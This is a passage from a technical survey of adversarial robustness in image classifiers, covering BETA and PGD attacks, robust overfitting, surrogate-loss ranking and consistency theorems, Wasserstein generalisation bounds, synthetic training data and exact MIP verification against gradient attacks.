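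BETA was nearly as strong as AutoAttack when used to test trained models. On nine of the strongest networks on RobustBench, accuracy under 30 steps of BETA was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack, and BETA took about a fifth of the time. One of AutoAttack's targeted attacks, run for the same number of steps, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine. Targeting each wrong label separately therefore seems to matter more than the particular margin BETA uses. Gowal and co-workers had already found in 2019 that attacks which target each label this way give more accurate estimates of robustness.

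The training experiments used a ResNet-18, a standard mid-sized image network, at $\varepsilon=8/255$. Robust overfitting appeared in the PGD run, where robust accuracy on test images jumped after the first learning-rate cut and then declined. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of five attacks, for the checkpoint that did best on held-out data and for the final checkpoint.

| Training method | Clean accuracy, last checkpoint | Under attack, best checkpoint | Under attack, last checkpoint |
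|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.2% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.4% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART, 10 steps | 77.2% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.3% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 81.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

BETA training nearly eliminated the decline. With early stopping its advantage was small, and 10-step BETA did slightly worse than MART.

Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of the wrong surrogate. Their experiment can't show whether the surrogate is responsible, because BETA changes the attacker's objective and also gives the attacker nine searches per image instead of one. PGD training with nine restarts would be a fairer comparison. The argument for the margin applies equally to training and test images, so it gives no reason to expect a gap between them.

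### Which losses rank models by robust accuracy

A developer also uses the worst-case loss to compare models, since training replaces one set of parameters with another that has a lower loss. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) ask when this comparison gives the same ranking as robust accuracy. They assume that the inner maximisation is solved exactly over a Wasserstein ball of any order $p$ from 1 to infinity, with labels fixed.

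Their first theorem concerns losses that depend on the label $y$ and the vector of scores $s$. Suppose that, for every finite dataset, every radius and every pair of models, the model with the higher worst-case error rate also has the higher worst-case loss. Then the loss must have the form

$$\ell(y,s)=b_y+a\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the scores } s \text{ misclassify } y],\qquad a>0,$$

where $b_y$ depends only on the label. The converse is easy. The attacker cannot change labels, so the offsets add the same constant to every model's loss, and $a$ only rescales the error rate.

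To prove the forward direction, Le and colleagues build pairs of models that any other loss would rank wrongly:

- **Correct scores with unequal losses.** Suppose two correct predictions have losses of 0.1 and 0.6, and an error has a loss of 1.1. One model gets 0.1 on 60% of the data and errs on the remaining 40%, for an average of 0.5. Another gets 0.6 everywhere and never errs. The model with 40% errors has the lower loss, so all correct predictions for a label must have the same loss.
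- **Errors with unequal losses.** A model that makes many mild errors can have a lower average loss than one that makes fewer severe errors. All errors on a label must therefore have the same loss too.
- **Labels with unequal penalties.** If an error adds less to the loss for one label than for another, a model can err more often on the cheap label and still have the lower average. The step $a$ must be the same for all labels.

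These pairs involve no attacker. The proof extends the argument to a positive radius by spacing the data points far apart and giving each model constant scores in a region around each point. An attacker with a fixed budget can then move only a negligible share of the mass to a region with different scores. The theorem is therefore mostly about surrogate losses in general, and it also holds at radius zero.

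Cross-entropy fails the condition. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 0.1 changes its cross-entropy but none of its predictions, so its robust accuracy stays the same.

### A model with almost no robustness and a lower loss

The second theorem of Le and colleagues shows that a model with robust accuracy arbitrarily close to zero can have a lower worst-case loss than a model with perfect robust accuracy. For any positive radius, there is a dataset on which this happens, provided the loss function meets two conditions. Some correct predictions must have a lower loss than every error, and the lowest loss for an error must be no higher than the highest loss for a correct prediction. Cross-entropy meets both conditions because, with $m$ classes, the loss of correct predictions ranges from 0 to $\log m$ and the loss of errors starts at $\log 2$. Margin losses and one of the losses used in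 AutoAttack also meet them.

In a two-class example of the construction for $p=\infty$, 95% of the data lies at position 0 on a line and 5% at $3\varepsilon$, all with the same label.

- Model A is correct and nearly certain everywhere except at the single point $\varepsilon$, where it gives the true label a probability just under one half. The attacker moves 95% of the data there and cannot bring the rest, which is $2\varepsilon$ away. Model A's robust accuracy is 5%, and its worst-case loss is about $0.95\times0.694+0.05\times0.01\approx0.66$.
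- Model B gives the true label a probability of 50.2% everywhere. Its robust accuracy is 100%, and its worst-case loss is 0.69.

For finite $p$, the proof puts all the data at one point and places the error at a distance of $\varepsilon/0.95^{1/p}$, so that the budget is exactly enough to move 95% of the mass that far.

Dividing each model's worst-case loss by $\log2$ gives an upper bound on its worst-case error rate, about 95% for A and over 99% for B. The bound is almost tight for A and useless for B, which is why the ranking reverses. The bound also limits how bad a reversal can be. A model with a worst-case error rate $e$ can have a lower worst-case loss than a perfectly robust model only if the robust model's worst-case loss exceeds $e\log2$.

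Models A and B are artificial, and the theorem doesn't establish how often trained networks behave like them. Le and colleagues therefore compared a ResNet-18 with eight other pretrained CIFAR-10 classifiers. They estimated both worst cases with their own distributional attack, choosing from the same candidate perturbations for each loss. On the full test set, one of the eight had higher robust accuracy than the ResNet-18 but a higher worst-case cross-entropy, at every $p$ they showed. Both estimates are lower bounds on the true worst cases, so these results are evidence of a reversal but don't prove it.

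Le and colleagues obtained the complete reversals by hand-picking images, using a single unmodified test image as the whole dataset for each of the eight pairs. In each pair, one model misclassified the image and the other classified it and every candidate perturbation correctly, yet the model that erred had the lower worst-case cross-entropy. For both models, the unmodified image had the highest loss among the candidates, so the attacker did not need to perturb it. These pairs show that trained networks can produce the pattern of points A and B in the opening table, but they are weak evidence about rankings over a whole test set.

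### Consistency and calibration

An older line of theory uses a weaker requirement than a correct ranking. A surrogate loss is consistent if, for every sequence of models whose expected loss approaches its lowest possible value, the error rate does too. Calibration is the same requirement applied to each input separately. If the learner may choose any measurable function, common convex losses such as the logistic and hinge losses meet both requirements in ordinary two-class classification, but they meet neither under adversarial attack.

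Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, proved that no convex loss is calibrated for linear models under attack. Convex losses fail at inputs where the two labels are about equally likely, because the loss is then lowest on average for a score near zero. Such a score puts the input next to the decision boundary, where an attacker can cause an error whichever label is correct. A model that committed firmly to either label would be right about half the time. Convex losses can be calibrated if the label probabilities stay a fixed distance away from one half, a condition called Massart noise.

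Bao and colleagues originally also claimed that calibration implies consistency, but withdrew this in a correction after Awasthi, Frank and colleagues found a counterexample in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021). Awasthi and colleagues concluded that many surrogates used in practice have no guarantee under attack, but they proved positive results under realisability assumptions, which roughly require the chosen family to contain a model that fits the data robustly.

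Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, showed that no convex loss is consistent under attack, and Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, found the exact condition. For a continuous, non-increasing loss $\phi$ of the signed score that tends to zero, consistency under attack holds if and only if

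$$\inf_{\alpha}\;\frac{\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)}{2}\;<\;\phi(0).$$

When the labels are evenly split, the condition requires a nonzero score $\alpha$ to have a lower expected loss than a score of zero. A convex $\phi$ cannot satisfy this, because the expected loss at $\alpha$ is the average of $\phi(\alpha)$ and $\phi(-\alpha)$, which convexity keeps at or above $\phi(0)$.

The counterexample for convex losses, which Frank and Niles-Weed adapted from Meunier's work, uses two classes with the same distribution over a ball small enough for the attacker to move any point to any other. Let the $n$-th model assign a score of $1/n$ to the centre and $-1/n$ everywhere else. The attacker can always reach a point with the wrong sign, so the error rate is 100% for every $n$. Yet the worst-case loss, $\phi(-1/n)$, approaches its lowest possible value, $\phi(0)$, as $n$ grows. A model that always predicts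 the same class has an error rate of only 50%.

In this example, always answering $+1$ and always answering $-1$ are equally good. This fits a later result in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024). Under reasonable assumptions on a data distribution, a convex loss is consistent for that distribution exactly when the most robust classifier is unique in a certain sense. A convex loss that is inconsistent for some distributions may therefore still be consistent for photographs.

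These results all assume an exact attacker and, except for those on linear models, a learner that can choose any measurable function. Robey's two-level problem gives the attacker the right objective, but convex losses still fail for the learner, because the problem is identical to the min-max problem when there are two classes.

### How a consistent loss can misrank two models

The ramp loss $\min\{1,\max\{0,1-s\}\}$, which Ho-Nguyen and Wright derived for linear classifiers, meets Frank and Niles-Weed's condition. They proved a stronger result for it and its rescaled versions:

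$$\text{excess robust error}\;\le\;\text{excess worst-case ramp loss}.$$

"Excess" means the amount above the lowest value any model can reach. The second theorem of Le and colleagues also covers this loss, so the loss is consistent, but it can still rank two models the wrong way round. Suppose some model can reach a worst-case loss of zero, and compare two others.

| Model | Lowest signed score within the ball | Worst-case ramp loss | Robust error |
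|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.1 on every image | 0.9 | 0% |
| D | 2 on 60% of images, −1 on the rest | 0.4 | 40% |

Model D has the lower loss but far more errors. This doesn't contradict consistency, because consistency concerns only what happens as the loss approaches its minimum, and both models are far from that minimum. The inequality also holds for both models, since 0 ≤ 0.9 and 0.4 ≤ 0.4.

The inequality leaves less room for misranking as the loss approaches its minimum. A model whose worst-case ramp loss is within 0.05 of the minimum has a robust error within five percentage points of the best possible. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) points out that consistency alone gives no such figure, because it does not describe how fast the error falls as the loss falls.

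## From the training sample to new data

A developer minimises the loss on a finite sample, then uses the model on new images. DRO offers a guarantee for the new images if its ball around the sample is large enough to contain the true distribution. The ball in adversarial training is far too small for that, and networks trained with PGD can lose robustness on new images while still gaining it on the training images.

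### When the ball contains the true distribution

Write $\hat P_n$ for the empirical distribution of $n$ training examples, and suppose that $W_p(P,\hat P_n)\le\delta$. The true distribution $P$ is then inside the ball of radius $\delta$ around the sample, so for every $\theta$

$$\mathbb{E}_P[L]\;\le\;\sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,\hat P_n)\le\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q[L].$$

The right-hand side depends only on the training data. The inequality holds for all $\theta$ at once, so it still holds when $\theta$ is chosen to fit those data. There is no such guarantee for the ordinary training loss.

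So far this bounds only the loss on unperturbed new images. If an attacker can also move $P$ by $\varepsilon$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]\;\le\;\sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,\hat P_n)\le\varepsilon+\delta}\mathbb{E}_Q[L].$$

A developer who trains at radius $\varepsilon$ has allowed for the attacker but not for sampling error.

### Why a small $W_\infty$ ball misses the true distribution

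Suppose $P$ puts half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and 51% of the sample falls at 0. Turning the sample into $P$ means moving 1% of the mass over a distance of 1, so $W_p=0.01^{1/p}$, which is 0.01 for $p=1$, 0.1 for $p=2$ and 1 for $p=\infty$. With more data, the imbalance typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ and $W_1$ shrinks with it, but $W_\infty$ stays at 1 unless the sample splits exactly in half.

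A $W_\infty$ ball of radius $8/255$ around the training sample contains $P$ only if practically every photograph drawn from $P$ is within eight brightness levels, in every pixel, of some training photograph with the same label. Photographs of different objects are much further apart than that. If points with different labels are infinitely far apart, the sample must also contain each label in exactly the true proportion, or the Wasserstein distance is infinite for every $p$.

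In *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024) reject the obvious remedy of training at a larger $W_\infty$ radius. They argue that a meaningful guarantee typically needs too large a radius, and that the $W_\infty$ ball allows no change of labels.

### The radius in high dimension

For finite $p$, the distance from the sample to $P$ does shrink as the sample grows, but slowly. With $d\ge3$ input values, the general bound on the expected $W_1$ distance falls only as $n^{-1/d}$, so halving the bound takes $2^d$ times as much data. For CIFAR-10, $d=3072$ and $2^d$ has 925 digits.

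A volume calculation shows that the slow rate can occur. Suppose images were spread evenly over the cube $[0,1]^{3072}$. An $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $r$ has volume $(2r)^{3072}$. At $r=0.49$, balls around 50,000 training images, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, cover less than $10^{-22}$ of the cube. Nearly all the mass is therefore more than 0.49 from every training image, and $W_1$ is at least about 0.49. A single uniform grey image at the centre would do almost as well as the 50,000 training images, since it is within 0.5 of every point in the cube.

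Real photographs fill only a tiny part of the cube. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, give a version of the rate that replaces $d$ with a measure of the data's intrinsic dimension. Even if that dimension were 20, halving the bound would take about a million times as much data.

### Guarantees that depend on the number of parameters

The ball does not have to contain $P$ for a guarantee to hold. It is enough that, for every model in the family, the worst-case loss around the sample is close to the worst-case loss around $P$. Sinha and colleagues take this route for their penalised training method, with movement penalty $\gamma$. Let $\phi_\gamma(\theta,x,y)$ be the highest value of the loss minus $\gamma$ times the squared distance moved. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, for all $\theta$, $\gamma$ and $\rho$ at once,

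$$\sup_{Q:\,W_2(Q,P)^2\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}[\phi_\gamma]+\epsilon_n(t).$$

The developer can compute the first two terms on the right when the loss is smooth and the penalty is large enough to make the inner problem concave. For a model with $k$ parameters, the sample-size term is

$$\epsilon_n(t)=b_1\sqrt{\frac{k(KR+M)}{n}}+b_2(KR+M)\sqrt{\frac tn}.$$

Here $K$ limits how fast the loss changes with the parameters, $R$ is the diameter of the allowed parameter set, $M$ bounds the loss at one reference setting, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are numerical constants. The bound now depends on the number of parameters instead of the number of input values. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so with 50,000 images $\sqrt{k/n}$ is about 15 before the other factors are included. For comparison, uniform guessing gives a loss of 2.3.

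Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too large for security-critical use, because they depend on the dimension and on how many distinct models the family contains. When they plotted the certificate against worst-case test performance on synthetic data and MNIST, they left out $\epsilon_n(t)$, so the plotted curve is not the guaranteed bound. The close match in those plots is still good evidence that the computable part of the bound tracks test performance.

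They suggest computing $\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}[\phi_\gamma]$ on test examples instead, which bounds the worst-case loss around that test set with no sample-size term. Estimating the loss around $P$ still involves sampling error, but for one finished model that error does not grow with the number of parameters. With 10,000 test images, for example, the standard error of a measured accuracy is at most half a percentage point. A test set can show how well a particular trained model generalises, but it cannot guarantee before training that the model will generalise well.

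Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, extend this kind of guarantee to more threat models. Their theorems cover the fixed ball used in PGD training, and also soft limits, under which the attacker may leave the ball at a cost. They assume independent samples and losses that:

- stay between 0 and some constant $\beta$;
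- change at a limited rate as the image moves;
- form a family that finitely many members can approximate to any precision.

Suppose training gets within $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ of the lowest possible worst-case loss on the sample. Then, except with probability at most $e^{-\epsilon^2n/(2\beta^2)}$, the model's worst-case loss on the population exceeds the lowest achievable value by less than

$$4D_n+\epsilon_{\text{opt}}+\epsilon.$$

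The complexity term $D_n$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ for a fixed family. The bound does not depend on the attack radius, whereas an earlier Wasserstein bound contained a factor that grew as the radius shrank.

With $\beta=5$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and 50,000 images, the probability of failure from an unlucky sample is only about 1 in 22,000. The obstacle is $D_n$, which is again typically of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ for a family with $k$ parameters. The theorem also takes $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ as given and does not show that PGD training makes it small. Making it small would require nearly solving both the inner maximisation and the outer problem.

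Birrell and Shen prove similar results for classification when the adversary can both perturb the examples and reweight them. The reweighting lets training concentrate on the most damaging examples.

### Central limit theorems for adversarial risk

Kim and Kwon ask how much the lowest achievable adversarial risk varies from sample to sample. Their learner may choose any measurable function that assigns probabilities to the labels, and its loss is one minus the probability of the true label. The attacker pays a transport cost instead of obeying a fixed limit. Write $R_n$ for the lowest achievable risk on a sample. Under the conditions below, they prove

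$$\sqrt n\,\big(R_n-\mathbb{E}[R_n]\big)\;\to\;\mathcal N\big(0,\operatorname{Var}_P[g(x,y)]\big),$$

where $g$ solves the dual transport problem and describes, roughly, how much each labelled image contributes to the risk.

The cost must be strictly convex and grow faster than distance, as $(\text{distance}/\varepsilon)^p$ does for $p>1$, and $g$ must be unique. For two classes, $g$ is provably unique when each class has a density with connected support, except in a degenerate case where it is unique only up to constants.

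The fluctuations therefore shrink as $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension. However, the theorem centres them on the average sample risk, which may differ from the population risk. A second theorem centres them on the population risk, but it requires adding smooth random noise to the images and a condition on the tails of the data. Kim and Kwon also bound how far a classifier fitted to the sample falls short of the best one, but this bound again has the slow $n^{-1/d}$ rate.

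The theorems exclude the fixed perturbation limit used in ordinary PGD training because a tiny change in the data can then make the risk jump. For example, suppose three equally likely classes lie at $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the attacker can move each point by an $\ell_1$ distance of at most 1. The attacker can move all three classes to the origin, where the best classifier is wrong two thirds of the time. If the third class starts any further out, the attacker can no longer move it to the origin. The attacker can then confuse only the other two classes, and the risk drops to one third. The theorems also don't cover neural networks, cross-entropy or the training algorithm.

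### Robust overfitting

Because the available bounds are so loose, the gap for real networks has to be measured experimentally. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, ran adversarial training well past the point of best test performance. They used four image datasets and two norms, and measured accuracy under PGD throughout. The table compares the best checkpoint, chosen on the test set, with the average over the last five epochs.

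| Dataset | $\ell_\infty$: best | $\ell_\infty$: end | $\ell_2$: best | $\ell_2$: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 61.0% | 54.4% | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% | 37.0% | 5.2% |

For ImageNet they continued training publicly released robust models. On CIFAR-10 the best result came shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. From then on the loss on attacked training images kept falling while the loss on attacked test images rose. Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent this and lowered the peak. Wider networks were more robust both at their best and at the end, but the gap remained. (Robust overfitting is a separate failure from catastrophic overfitting, in which single-step training suddenly loses its resistance to PGD.)

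The decline also distorted comparisons between methods. TRADES had reported 56.6% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, using an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES training to the end, accuracy under attack fell to 49.4%. Ordinary PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% on the same architecture against the same attack. The advantage credited to TRADES had therefore come from early stopping.

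They then tried the usual remedies for overfitting on a smaller CIFAR-10 network.

| Remedy | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| $\ell_1$ penalty on weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| $\ell_2$ penalty on weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout (masking part of each image) | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup (blending pairs of images) | 53.7% | 50.9% |
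| Extra images with machine-made labels | 59.8% | 52.9% |

In the early-stopping row, the last column refers to the checkpoint selected with 1,000 held-out training images. No other remedy beat that checkpoint at the end of training. The only clear improvement came from combining early stopping with 500,000 extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier. Without early stopping, accuracy in the run with extra images varied widely from epoch to epoch.

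### Extra and synthetic data

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used training images generated by a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into pictures. Without these images, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack was nearly 60 percentage points in the last epoch. Robust overfitting eased as the number of generated images grew. Robey and colleagues had blamed robust overfitting on the attacker's use of cross-entropy, but adding data helps without changing the attacker's objective. This suggests that a shortage of data is the main cause, though cross-entropy may contribute.

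Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, compare CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at $8/255$.

| Synthetic images | Network | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-34-10 | 200 | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 400 | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 800 | 91.4% | 64.0% |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 2,400 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
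| 50 million | WRN-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 94.4% | 71.3% |

WRN stands for wide residual network and ViT for vision transformer. Not all of the gain comes from the extra images, because network size and training time also vary. But doubling the epochs at one million images added only 0.6 points, so longer training alone probably explains little of the initial jump. Huang and colleagues reached 72.0% by also training the transformer's internal features to match those of the diffusion model.

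These generators were trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images. Drawing more samples from them brings the training set closer to the generator's distribution but does not reduce any distance between that distribution and $P$.

Generated images also raise verified accuracy, so the gains do not come only from attacks failing to find perturbations. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports increases of up to 5.28 points, reaching 41.78% on CIFAR-10 at $8/255$. The gap between training and test accuracy mostly disappeared, whether one, five or ten million images were added.

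More data may not bring robust accuracy to 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a scaling study on CIFAR-10 in which robustness levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images no longer show their original class and fool people too.

### Separate budgets for attacks and sampling error

Selvi and colleagues give sampling error its own budget, for two-class logistic regression. The attacker may move each input by up to $\alpha$, and the distribution of unattacked data may be anywhere in a $W_1$ ball of radius $\delta$ around the sample. The logistic loss under attack is still convex and changes at a limited rate, so the combined problem has a tractable convex form. If labels cannot change, inputs can be any real vectors and both budgets use the same norm, it reduces to

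$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{\alpha\|w\|_*-y\,w^\top x}\big)\Big]+\delta\|w\|_*.$$

The attack budget appears inside the loss, and the sampling budget is an ordinary weight penalty. Goodfellow and colleagues compared these two kinds of term as alternatives, but here they protect against different errors.

A $W_1$ ball large enough to contain $P$ with high confidence also contains many implausible distributions, and guarding against them makes the model too conservative. Selvi and colleagues therefore draw a second ball around an auxiliary dataset, such as synthetic data or records from another region. Its radius must allow for the auxiliary data's own sampling error and for the distance between their source and $P$. If both balls contain $P$, so does their intersection, and the learner can ignore distributions outside it while keeping the same guarantee.

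The smaller set is harder to optimise over. Selvi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for the logistic loss, even with no attacker, and solve a convex relaxation instead. They report that their method outperformed benchmark approaches on standard datasets. They choose the radii mainly by cross-validation, which can find values that work well but does not ensure that either ball contains $P$. Choosing the radii in a principled way requires estimating how far the auxiliary source is from $P$. The convex reformulation also does not carry over to deep networks.

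## Gradient attacks measured against exact verification

On a small ReLU network, an exact verifier can find the true worst case and so count the errors that PGD misses. In early measurements on MNIST networks, PGD missed between 11% and 43% of the correctly classified images that an allowed perturbation could make the network misclassify. Gradient attacks that use much more computation miss fewer errors. But on networks trained only to resist attacks, there are still many images for which attacks find no error and verifiers can't prove that none exists.

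### Why the exact problem is NP-hard

A ReLU network is linear wherever the on/off pattern of its units stays fixed. Within each such region, finding the point where a wrong label leads by the most is a linear program, which is easy to solve. The difficulty is the number of regions, since $N$ units have up to $2^N$ patterns. The NP-hardness result of Sinha and colleagues means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size.

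Finding an exact attack is hard because an exact attacker could solve satisfiability, a standard NP-complete problem. In satisfiability, one is given clauses such as "A or B or not C" and must decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies them all. An exact attacker could decide this as follows.

1. Give each logical variable a pixel $x_i$, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Start from a uniform grey image of value $1/2$ and set $\varepsilon=1/2$, so that the attacker can reach every image.
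2. For the clause above, add the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_C-x_A-x_B)$. On a purely black-and-white image it equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Treat the other clauses in the same way.
3. For each pixel, add $x_i-\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i-1)$, which is the distance from $x_i$ to the nearer of 0 and 1.
4. Let the true label's score be the sum $T$ of all these terms, and give the only wrong label a constant score of $1/2$.

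If some assignment satisfies every clause, the matching image has $T=0$ and the network misclassifies it. If no assignment does, $T$ is at least 1 everywhere, because moving a total distance $D$ away from the nearest black-and-white image lowers a failed clause's unit by at most $D$ but adds $D$ to the pixel terms. The network therefore has an adversarial example exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause.

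This rules out a fast general method, assuming P ≠ NP, but a particular trained network may be much easier. (Sinha's penalised training avoids the problem when the network is smooth and the penalty on movement is large enough to make the attacker's problem concave. A large penalty keeps the perturbations small, so this works only for small to moderate budgets.)

### One ReLU as linear constraints

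Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the whole attack as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a unit receives $z$ and outputs $h=\max(0,z)$, and the verifier already knows that $l\le z\le u$ for every image in the ball. If $l\ge0$, the unit is always on and $h=z$. If $u\le0$, it is always off and $h=0$. Otherwise the unit is unstable, and the program needs a binary variable $a$:

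$$h\ge z,\qquad h\ge0,\qquad h\le ua,\qquad h\le z-l(1-a),\qquad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

Take $l=-1$ and $u=3$. With $a=0$ the constraints become $h\ge0$, $h\le0$ and $h\ge z$, so $h=0$ and $z\le0$. With $a=1$ they give $h\ge z$ and $h\le z$, so $h=z$ and $z\ge0$. Together, the two settings reproduce the ReLU exactly.

The program combines these constraints with the linear layers and the limits on each pixel, and the solver searches for a point where a wrong label outscores the true one. Given enough time, it either finds one or proves that none exists. Such a verifier is called complete.

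Incomplete verifiers save time by relaxing the problem, for example by letting $a$ take any value between 0 and 1. At $z=0$, setting $a=1/4$ then allows any $h$ up to 0.75, although the real output is 0. These errors build up through the layers, so the relaxed problem can contain a misclassification that no image produces. Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect on small MNIST networks with ordinary training. Under $\ell_\infty$, the best incomplete verifier certified less than half the true distance to the nearest error, so it could certify a network that was robust at 0.1 only up to about 0.05.

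Branch and bound uses the relaxation to organise an exact search:

1. Compute a lower bound on the true label's lead over the whole ball. If the bound is positive, the image is robust.
2. Otherwise pick an unstable unit and split the problem in two, with the unit on in one half and off in the other.
3. Bound each half, discard any half with a positive bound, and keep splitting the rest.

Once every unit is fixed, the bound is exact. *Branch and Bound for PL-NN Verification* (2019) presents earlier verifiers as special cases of branch and bound.

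Verification time depends mainly on the number of unstable ReLUs. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks at $\varepsilon=0.1$, each with 4,804 ReLUs. The network trained to have a provable bound on its loss had an average of 121 unstable ReLUs per image, and verifying an image took 3.5 seconds. The network trained with PGD had 546 and took 136 seconds. A CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs took only 15 seconds per image because fewer than 2,000 were unstable, but it classified just 27% of clean images correctly.

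### Random restarts and provably smallest perturbations

Mądry and colleagues ran the 100,000 restarts on five images from each dataset and found maxima about as far apart as random points in the ball. Because the losses at these maxima were so similar, they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do significantly better than PGD.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), PGD runs from different starting points reached similar losses on MNIST, but restarts still made the attack stronger. Using 20 restarts of the 40-step attack instead of one lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%. For an image near the decision boundary, a slightly higher loss can be enough to change the label. *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (2019) tested the conjecture that PGD is the strongest attack that uses gradients. Its attack combined gradient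 steps with guaranteed bounds on the network's output and used 100,000 starting points. The paper reported an average relative improvement of 47% over PGD on three adversarially trained MNIST networks, so PGD is not the strongest such attack.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) compared the Carlini–Wagner attack with an exact benchmark. They ran the attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label, on ten MNIST images, targeting all nine wrong labels for each. They then used Reluplex, a complete verifier, to search for a smaller perturbation, halving the range of possible distances until it was narrower than 0.001. The network had three layers and only 24 hidden units in each.

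In the $\ell_\infty$ runs that finished, the attack's perturbations were on average about 12% larger than the true minimum. Carlini and colleagues took this as support for Mądry's conjecture. They also found many cases where the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's perturbation, because the gradient initially led away from it. Random starting steps did not help much, but a small step towards the true minimum did.

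An average gap of 12% in distance can matter a lot at a fixed radius. If the nearest error is at distance 0.095 but the attack only finds one at 0.106, a test at $\varepsilon=0.1$ wrongly counts the image as robust.

The same experiment gave good evidence that PGD training works. On the 35 cases that the verifier finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average distance to the nearest error from 0.039 to 0.165. The attack's shortfall was about the same on both networks, so training had not simply made errors harder to find. But in seven of those cases, the nearest error moved closer. The verifier also timed out on 52 of the 90 cases for the ordinary network, so the comparison covers only the easier ones.

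### Counting the errors that PGD misses

Tjeng and colleagues resolved all 10,000 MNIST test images for five combinations of network and radius. The first four rows below show results for small convolutional networks, each trained with a provable bound for its own radius. The last row is for a PGD-trained network with two hidden layers of 200 units.

| Radius | Clean error | Error under PGD | Exact error | Share of attackable images PGD missed |
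|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| 0.1 (PGD-trained) | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |

The last column leaves out images that the network misclassifies even without a perturbation. At $\varepsilon=0.4$, for instance, perturbations could flip 22.85% of all images, and PGD failed on 9.76%. Some of these misses may come from the attack's loss function rather than its search, because the verifier searches directly for a misclassification.

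PGD mostly failed on images whose nearest error lay close to the edge of the ball. According to Tjeng and colleagues, when the nearest error is farther from the image, less of the ball contains errors, so the gradient leads to one from fewer starting points. They point out that a network could be trained to have its nearest errors just inside the ball, which would make it appear robust when tested with PGD even though it is not.

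*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) gives an example of PGD missing a successful attack. For one handwritten 8, the network still classified the worst image PGD found as an 8, but an exact solver found an allowed perturbation that the network classified as a 2. In a two-dimensional slice through the ball of allowed perturbations, the misclassified region occupied one corner, and over much of the slice the gradient pushed PGD in another direction.

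Attacks that optimise directly over a ReLU network's linear regions avoid some of this dependence on gradients. Croce and Hein (2018) proposed one in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, and Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) extended it to larger networks in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*. In their tests, robust accuracy under this attack was similar to or significantly lower than under PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which had therefore overestimated robustness in some cases.

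### Errors left after 500 restarts

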